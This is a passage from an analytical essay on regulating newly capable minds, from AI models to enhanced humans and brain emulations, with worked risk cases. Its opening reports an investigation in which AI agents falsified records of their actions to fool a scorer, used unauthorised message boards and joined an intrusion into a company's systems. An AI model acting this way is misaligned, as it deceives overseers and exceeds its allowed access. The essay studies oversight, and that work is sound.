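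The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These were easy to spot and mostly aimed at fooling the automatic scorer rather than people. Still, an agent's track record is of little use in deciding how much autonomy to grant if the agent can edit it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an internal model that OpenAI described as "highly-persistent". These shares don't show which model was more inclined to join in, because we don't know how many agents ran on each. But agents on GPT-5.6 Sol did join, so the problem wasn't confined to one model.

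The investigation had narrow limits. It covered only behaviour from 7 to 13 July, although Greenblatt notes that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and that the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after the 13th. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. METR also had so much material that it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable".

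OpenAI says it has since deactivated and encrypted the internal model and barred its researchers from using it. This withdrew all autonomy from every copy of the model, including any that had refused to take part. If 700 of a company's employees had joined an attack, the company could have dismissed only those 700.

### A 14-day wait for new models

Dario Amodei has promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which better models build better models.

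Like the ban on night driving, the wait restricts one task. Under Amodei's wording, Anthropic can still use the new model for other work, including safety research, and can keep using the previous model to improve the next one.

Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small first step. The essay suggests that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demands. It also reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

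Häggström finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. If today's AI is six generations away from one that nobody can control, the waits add up to 84 days. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is more favourable. In Lifland's model of AI progress, 14-day waits, if a company kept them up throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. Lifland wants longer waits but thinks the short one is good practice. He expects it to achieve more than Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training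 its next model, which amounts to a delay of two or three days in the same forecast.

Both judge the wait by how much time it provides. The wait has another weakness as a step towards autonomy, which is that Amodei's wording doesn't require the model to show anything before day 15. By contrast, a learner driver who holds a permit for six months also has to practise and then pass a test.

The amount of evidence available after 14 days also depends on the kind of mind being assessed. If a thousand copies of a model work under supervision for two weeks, they produce 14,000 days of work, or about 38 years. A neuroscientist who had taken the clinic's treatment and wanted to help improve it would produce ten days of work in the same period. A neutral rule should therefore specify the evidence required and let the waiting time vary. It would still need a minimum number of days for both, because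 reviewers don't work faster when there is more evidence to read.

### Rules for insiders, human and AI

Autonomy is already one of the criteria in Anthropic's policy for which models its Risk Reports must cover. The reports must include any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if customers never have access to it.

Anthropic's rules for insiders, such as the planned search of development logs, cover people as well as models. Anthropic also recommends that every frontier developer be able to argue that a malicious employee with the highest level of access would not gain much help in causing a catastrophe. The controls would have to bind even the chief executive and the engineers with the most access, because employees can use internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and some could alter a model.

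The rules apply to everyone with the same access, so they single out neither an enhanced engineer nor the chief executive. But the limits on the chief executive are among the industry-wide steps that Anthropic says it cannot promise to take alone. That excuse is weak here, because a company loses very little by stopping its own chief executive from misusing a model, whereas it may fall behind its rivals if it pauses training.

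The policy also treats people and models differently in ways that access doesn't explain. It says a developer should produce evidence that its models are not inclined to deceive or sabotage, but it asks for no such evidence about employees. If AI systems have done much of the research behind a safety assessment, the developer should consider whether those systems manipulated it. Employees might also bias an assessment, especially if they own shares in the company. Anthropic recognises this danger in outside reviewers and doesn't allow them to have a financial interest in the company.

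Employees get protections that models don't. They can report violations anonymously, the company promises to protect them from retaliation, and their contracts are not allowed to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. The policy sets up no reporting channel for models. Such a channel would be useful even if models have no interests to protect, because a model working beside hundreds of others may be the first to notice that some of them are cheating. In Vaid's experiments, warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating.

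Someone also has to enforce the rules against the company's leaders. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the board normally learns of their decision afterwards. At least 200 employees see the unredacted reports, which makes a cover-up harder. A yearly outside review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. A limit on the chief executive would work only if someone the chief executive can't dismiss oversaw the controls.

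### Roles that people can decline

Employees accept such rules when they take the job, receive a salary in return, and can resign. Even so, the law limits how their employer can monitor them. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The Romanian courts had failed to check, among other things, whether the company had warned him how closely it would monitor him.

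Role-based rules can extend beyond a single employer. The state licenses drivers, pilots and surgeons, and controls who may handle dangerous pathogens. Each rule protects others from a specific activity, and most people can lead an ordinary life without that activity. Where giving it up is hard, the rules often allow exceptions. California lets a teenager with a provisional licence drive to work at night if she has no other reasonable transport and carries a note from her employer.

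Such rules would apply to the enhanced biologist when she entered a pathogen laboratory, ordered DNA or joined an AI company. They wouldn't apply while she sat at home thinking about viruses, because she would have no role there. A regulator could try to close this gap by treating high intelligence as a role. But because she could never resign from it, this would restrict her liberty and need a much stronger justification.

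An AI agent has no private life comparable to an employee's. Somebody has to start it, pay for its computing and give it access to tools, so a developer can put rules on everything it does without intruding on a private life. But the agent hasn't chosen its job and can't leave it, so consent can't justify the rules as it does for employees. If some models turn out to have moral standing, their developers will need another justification, such as the danger to others. A person whose brain had been emulated would probably want both a job and a private life, and the rules for her job shouldn't apply to her private life.

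The rules for insiders also don't cover agents that run outside any company. Someone who downloads a model's weights can give the model full autonomy on a home computer, where no employer keeps logs and no board hears complaints. Rules can still apply when the agent needs something from others. For example, a DNA supplier can screen an order the same way whether it comes from the agent, its owner or the biologist.

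## A neutral standard written out and tried on cases

A supplier can ignore who placed a DNA order because it has only one transaction to judge. A regulator who must decide whether a company may release a model, or whether a clinic may treat a client, needs a longer procedure. The procedure below draws on AI developers' policies, drug approval and the ethics of quarantine. It is meant for analysis, and no government or company uses it. The applicant is whoever wants to take a step, such as releasing a model, selling a treatment or copying a mind. The subject is the mind whose ability or freedom would grow.

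1. The regulator estimates how much harm the step would add each year, from the number of newly able actors, the share who would attempt an attack, their chance of success and the damage. It adds up what all applicants have contributed since a fixed date, and it estimates the worst single event separately.
2. It weighs each piece of evidence about ability and disposition by how often a dangerous mind would have produced the same evidence. Remaining doubt counts as risk, at the same rate for people and machines.
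3. If the harm is over the limit, the regulator looks for the mildest condition that would bring it under.
4. It rules out conditions that would violate the rights of a being with moral standing. Where standing is uncertain, it prefers conditions that someone can later undo.
5. It counts the benefits as carefully as the harms. They can justify going over the yearly limit if no safer version of the step would deliver most of them, but they cannot justify breaching the limit on a single event.
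6. Someone who gains nothing from the answer makes the decision, publishes the reasons, and reviews it on a fixed date or whenever the subject changes.
7. A subject with moral standing can appeal to an independent tribunal, whatever the applicant wants.

The regulator considers conditions before benefits so that large benefits don't excuse preventable harm. Suppose a model would save 500 lives a year through medical research and cause 200 expected deaths, which a filter would cut to 20. If the regulator weighed benefits first, 500 would outweigh 200, and the developer could skip the filter even though it would prevent 180 expected deaths a year.

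Sometimes the only condition strong enough would violate someone's rights. The regulator can then refuse a treatment that hasn't happened yet, but it must accept more risk from someone already treated, unless the danger is serious enough to meet the strict criteria for quarantine.

In the six cases below, the limit is 50 expected deaths a year, no earlier applicant has used any of it, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people. These and most of the other numbers in the cases are invented.

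| Case | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Model with downloadable weights | Refuse, unless the weights lack the dangerous ability or add nothing to what people can already download | Nobody can recall it |
| Hosted model behind access controls | Approve with filters, vetting and logs | The developer can tighten the controls later |
| Unenhanced genius | Nothing to approve | Nobody took a step, and she has full standing |
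| Cohort selected as embryos | Approve the clinics and leave the children alone | The gain is small and arrives slowly |
| Person whose implant connects to an AI | Approve the implant, and control the AI as a hosted model | The AI runs outside her body |
| Emulated human brain | Treat one as a person, and require approval for copies and extra speed | Copying multiplies any mistake about its character |

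### The same model released in two ways

An AI model that would add 200 expected deaths a year without safeguards passes if the developer keeps it on its own servers and filters block 90% of attempts at misuse, which lowers the figure to 20. If the filters turn out to block only 70%, the figure is 60, and the developer can tighten them or suspend the service the same afternoon.

Once the developer publishes the weights, the figure returns to at least 200, and no later review can bring it down. Publication lets independent researchers study the model and small firms use it without depending on its maker. But hosting would already deliver most of the medical benefits, so only the extra benefits of publication count against the 180 extra deaths.

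The developer could instead remove the dangerous ability before publishing. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered texts on dangerous biology out of the training data for a fairly small model. The model resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training, although it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. A developer who showed the same resistance in a frontier model, including when it could search the web, would have a good case for publishing.

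### The genius and the selected children

The mathematician John von Neumann helped design the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and early in the Cold War he argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up an arsenal. The American government vetted him for his posts, but nobody had to approve his intelligence. Nobody would have to under the standard either, because no applicant made him a genius, so there is no application to refuse. He would face only the rules for his laboratory and his government posts.

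A biologist whose ability was raised by a treatment should face the same rules as a natural genius with the same ability and an equally good record. If the treatment leaves real doubt about her motives, she may need closer supervision in a pathogen laboratory for a while.

Von Neumann's case also shows a gap in the standard. His most dangerous ability may have been persuading officials, and he was doing his job when he used it. The estimate of added harm covers attacks but doesn't help assess bad advice to a government.

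For the children, suppose clinics select 100,000 embryos and each gains 6 IQ points, about what the best published score would give before any correction for test noise. About 470 of them would have IQs above 145, compared with about 135 in an ordinary group of the same size. Even if all the extra 335 became leading virologists, each with an ordinary expert's attack rate of one in 10 million and a 20% chance of success, they would add less than one expected death a year.

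The clinics therefore pass easily, and nobody needs to watch the children. If the gain were 40 points, about 37,000 of the 100,000 would be above 145. Very few of them would study viruses, but a regulator would have good reason to start with a few hundred children and see how they turned out. That would take about twenty years, and the delay would do serious harm if the later children would have cured diseases.

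### A person joined to an AI

When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a DeepMind employee placed the stones for it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, Nyholm imagines a version in which the employee hears the moves through a hidden earbud. Lee would think he was facing a better player, though the employee might barely know the rules.

An examiner who tested this man without the earbud would learn nothing about what he could do with it, so a test of ability has to assess the man and the earbud together. Disposition is harder to assess, because either the person or the AI could start something harmful.

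The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers have argued that a tool can become part of someone's mind. As Nyholm summarises their tests, the tool must be a constant and reliable part of the person's life, its information must be easy to access, and the person must be disposed to endorse that information automatically. Karina Vold, who has applied the idea to AI, thinks it fits less well the more independently a system works. Chalmers has suggested that even ChatGPT may be too independent to count as part of its user's mind.

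If the AI behind the implant plans and acts by itself, the examiner should assess it separately, like any other AI agent. If the wearer directs it closely, her own character matters more. But automatically endorsing what the AI suggests, which helps make it part of her mind, also stops her from checking it. Examiners should therefore test the pair together as well, for instance by having the AI give the wearer bad advice in a harmless exercise and counting how often she notices.

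Today's implants would add little, partly because keyboards and mice are hard to beat, as *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* points out. Suppose 1,000 trained biologists would each have a 2% chance of succeeding in an attack with the AI on a phone and a 2.1% chance with it through an implant. If one in 100,000 attempts an attack each year, the implants add one expected death a year. The regulator can approve the implant as a medical device and apply the usual filters to the AI, since it would be odd to restrict the same model more tightly because someone uses it through an implant.

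The verdict would change if the model ran on a chip inside her head. Its maker might then be unable to withdraw that copy without surgery, which she has a right to refuse. Keeping the model on a server avoids this problem, but one faulty update could then change the advice to every wearer at once.

Even disconnecting a server can hurt the wearer. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an experimental implant that warned her of coming seizures, and she came to feel it was part of her. When the company that made it ran out of money, she had to have it removed against her wishes. Clark and Chalmers suggest asking whether interfering with a tool would amount to an assault on the person. In a case like Leggett's it might, so a wearer should be able to appeal before anyone cuts the connection, except in an emergency.

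### An emulated brain

To emulate a brain, engineers would scan it in detail and build software from the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, argue that this wouldn't require understanding the brain as a whole, only its parts and the local rules for how they change. An examiner with access to every number in the emulation might therefore still not know what it wanted.

Nobody is close to emulating a person. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest brain map so far, which covers a fruit fly's 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a simulated fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds. The simulation largely lacks learning, and the team set by hand how strongly certain brain signals move the body. Experts surveyed for *Futures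 with Digital Minds* (2025) gave reasons to expect human emulations only in the distant future or after AI matches people in general ability, if they come at all.

The case is still worth working through because an emulation would have a human character and could be copied like a file. Its human origin is a reason to trust it only if it reproduces the original person faithfully. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside a brain, from a simulation, which reproduces only their results. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would probably make up a memory, while an emulation would either remember the event or report that it couldn't.

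An interview about values might not reveal the difference between the two, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard way to evaluate its models. Engineers may also use machine learning to fill in what a scan misses. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that the resulting emulation could match a human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge. Every gap filled this way weakens the argument that the emulation is safe because the original person was decent.

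Suppose a company emulates a leading virologist whose attack would succeed one time in five. A perfect emulation has the same attack rate as the ordinary expert. A 1% doubt about its motives raises the estimate of that rate to about eleven times as high, as with the mildly treated virologist. The table gives the expected deaths per year, assuming that a mind running a thousand times faster has a thousand times as many chances to decide on an attack.

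| | One emulation at human speed | 10,000 at human speed | 10,000 at a thousand times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect emulation | 0.002 | 20 | 20,000 |
| Emulation with 1% doubt | 0.02 | 220 | 220,000 |

One emulation meets the standard under either assumption, but 10,000 copies meet it only if they are perfect, and at high speed they fail by a wide margin. Because the copies share one character, examiners who misjudged the original would face 10,000 attackers. The regulator would have to check that possibility against the limit on a single event, even if the yearly average looked acceptable.

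In an interview with Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that emulations would have mostly the same range of desires as people, and that most would descend from the few hundred humans who were most productive in their economy. If one founder in a hundred is a psychopath, 300 founders would include about three, and a million copies of each founder would produce about three million psychopaths with only three distinct personalities.

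Choosing the founders carefully would help, and *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) argues for a thorough process to decide whom to emulate first. But if a founder's descendants compete, vetting the founder becomes a weaker guide to what they will be like, because many rounds of selection might produce emulations very different from even a kind founder. Cold Takes' *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* describes people who copy themselves hundreds of times, try different approaches to a problem and keep only the most successful version. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that evolutionary pressure would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

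A faithful emulation at human speed should have a person's rights, including the right to appeal and protection from deletion or forced editing. Those rights make copying an emulation more serious than copying an AI model. A developer that regrets starting 10,000 instances of a hosted model can switch them off. But 10,000 emulations might each have a claim to go on living, so the regulator can't reverse its approval, much as it couldn't reverse the publication of a model's weights.

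The strength of that claim may depend on how long each copy has lived. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), offers a human's uniqueness as a practical reason to treat killing a human differently from deleting an emulation. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *New in Draft*, suggests that a duplicate's death matters more as its memories and relationships diverge from the original's. He also calculates that even if every AI person could duplicate only once a year, the population could grow a thousandfold in a decade. A regulator should therefore cap the number of copies as well as the pace of copying.

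The security of the computers matters too, since a thief who stole the file could run as many copies as he could afford. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would be safer if people could secure the computers it runs on. They also think it would be safer if it came sooner, while slower processors made its effects more gradual. Hardware has become much faster since they wrote, so keeping the effects gradual may now require a limit on speed.

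### Whether the standard would police talent

A regulator who must count newly able people will want to identify them, and the worry is that it might begin by testing the clinic's clients and end by testing gifted students. This is a fair concern, because education also makes people newly able. A doctoral programme in virology is the same kind of step as the clinic's treatment, so there is no reason to exclude it from a neutral standard.

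The programme would pass. Its fifty graduates a year would add about 0.05 expected deaths a year if each had the ordinary expert's attack rate and a 10% chance of success. But since 2007 Britain has required many foreign students to get security clearance before postgraduate study in certain sensitive subjects. Americans, Canadians and EU citizens are exempt. The rule may roughly track which states have worrying weapons programmes, but it treats two equally safe applicants differently because of their nationality.

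Rules attached to activities, such as screening every DNA order, are the best protection because they don't require a list of clever people. The standard should forbid the regulator from compiling one. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, written in a personal capacity on OpenAI's blog, Ball (2026) accepts that a small class of serious risks needs collective action but wants that action to be "as narrow and modest as possible". Ball also thinks a world in which any malicious individual could easily harm millions would have the wrong balance of power.

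This answer doesn't remove the objection completely. The clinic has to keep medical records, and a frightened government could seize them. A ban on lists works only to the extent that courts enforce it.

### Whether it is neutral in words only

Copying, speed and shared faults all raise the estimate of harm, and AI systems currently have far more of all three than people do. A critic could therefore reasonably call the standard a rule against machines, even though it doesn't mention them.

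American employment law has dealt with a similar complaint. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power, a company that required a high school diploma and test scores for certain jobs. The requirements applied to everyone, but they excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate and had no demonstrated connection to the work. A safety standard that considers whether a mind can be copied would pass the court's test, because copying affects the danger the standard is meant to limit, and ten thousand dangerous minds can do more damage than one.

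Being copyable also counts against human minds when they have that property, as in the case of the emulated virologist. An AI system could lack it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has discussed "mortal" computers, in which what a network has learned can't be separated from the hardware that learned it. Such a system would face no extra restriction for copyability under the standard. Copying must also count in an AI system's favour, since a thousand copies of a good medical researcher might save a thousand times as many lives.

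The critic has a better argument, which is that the gate applies to every AI system, because somebody has to take a step to create one, but not to people, who are simply born. We can't justify this difference by expected harm. At the current homicide rate, the roughly 130 million people born this year will commit about half a million killings during their lives, and no regulator would approve a product expected to cause that many deaths.

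The exemption is justified by the parents' right to have children and the value of everything else those children will do. A company has no comparable right to build a model. If some AI systems had moral standing and wanted to create others, they might have a claim closer to the parents'. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) think that such systems' freedom to reproduce might still need limits, which they compare to campaign finance laws that restrict what billionaires may spend on political speech. They also want to prevent digital minds from becoming an abused lower caste, and a gate that people never have to pass could help create such a caste.

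### Executives, regulators and rival states

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy judge the risk assessments and also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves. Anthropic requires an outside review only when a report on a model that can automate AI research omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The trust that oversees the company can also ask for a review. The company chooses the reviewers with the trust's approval. The reviewers can publish their criticisms but cannot stop a release.

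Executives who act as gatekeepers can see all the evidence and decide within hours, but they lose money when they refuse. A clinic's owners would have the same problem. Anthropic itself writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate.

An outside regulator can also depend too much on the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators can also be too cautious, because the public blames officials for approving a deadly drug but rarely learns who was responsible when patients die waiting for a good one.

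No gatekeeper is free of bias, so the standard has to make the bias visible and give someone else the power to correct it. The applicant could supply the evidence, a regulator with its own evaluators could check it and decide, and a court could hear appeals against approvals and refusals. A levy on all applicants would fund the regulator. The fee would be the same for approvals and refusals, so although the regulator would still make mistakes, nobody in it would earn more by making them.

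This arrangement would fail if the government were the applicant. From the 1970s, East Germany gave steroids to thousands of athletes, including teenagers who often didn't know what they were taking. Its internationally accredited drug-testing laboratory at Kreischa tested athletes before they travelled so that they wouldn't be caught abroad. A state racing to enhance its soldiers or scientists could use its safety regulator in the same way, and its rivals would then cite its programme as a reason to start their own.

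The strength of that race would depend on the method. A government that selected embryos would wait decades for its first scientists, so an extra year of safety checks would add little to the delay. A drug that worked within weeks would create pressure much like that in AI, where a lead of a few months seems valuable. In either case, inspectors from other countries would be better placed to object than the state's own officials. But these inspectors would have reasons to exaggerate or to steal the method, so an international body not funded by any single state would need to check their findings. The inspectors would also need states to let them in, and states with the most worrying programmes would be the least likely to agree.

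### Examining minds abler than the examiners

Even an impartial examiner may not be clever enough to catch someone more able, though less able people sometimes do. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and strong chess player, has spent years investigating suspected cheating by grandmasters who would beat him at chess. He compares their moves with those of chess programs, which play better than any human. The method works because the programs are stronger than the suspects and not biased in their favor.

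Another approach is to have two able debaters argue in front of a weaker judge. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate the answers to questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges who followed the debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had only the questions. This is encouraging, but the judges lacked only information. They could have understood the stories if they had read them, whereas a regulator may be unable to follow a new kind of biology however much she reads about it.

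The examiner could also be an AI system. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a digital inspector with full access to a private computer. It would report whether it found a crime and then discard its other memories, and everyone could read its source code beforehand. This design would solve much of the privacy problem, but it wouldn't show that the inspector was trustworthy, particularly if it shared its training with the mind it was inspecting.

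People could build up to such an inspector gradually, using each generation of minds to examine a slightly more capable one, but small errors would accumulate. If each examination has a 95% chance of being sound and the errors are independent, a chain of ten has only about a 60% chance of containing no mistake. Enhanced human examiners would face the same difficulty, because somebody would have to vet them first.

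When no examiner can judge a mind, doubt about it stays high, and under the standard it should do only work that others can check by the results. A vaccine designed by such a mind can still go through an ordinary clinical trial. There is no comparable trial for a plan to reorganise a country's defences, so officials who relied on one would have to trust a mind that had never passed an examination.
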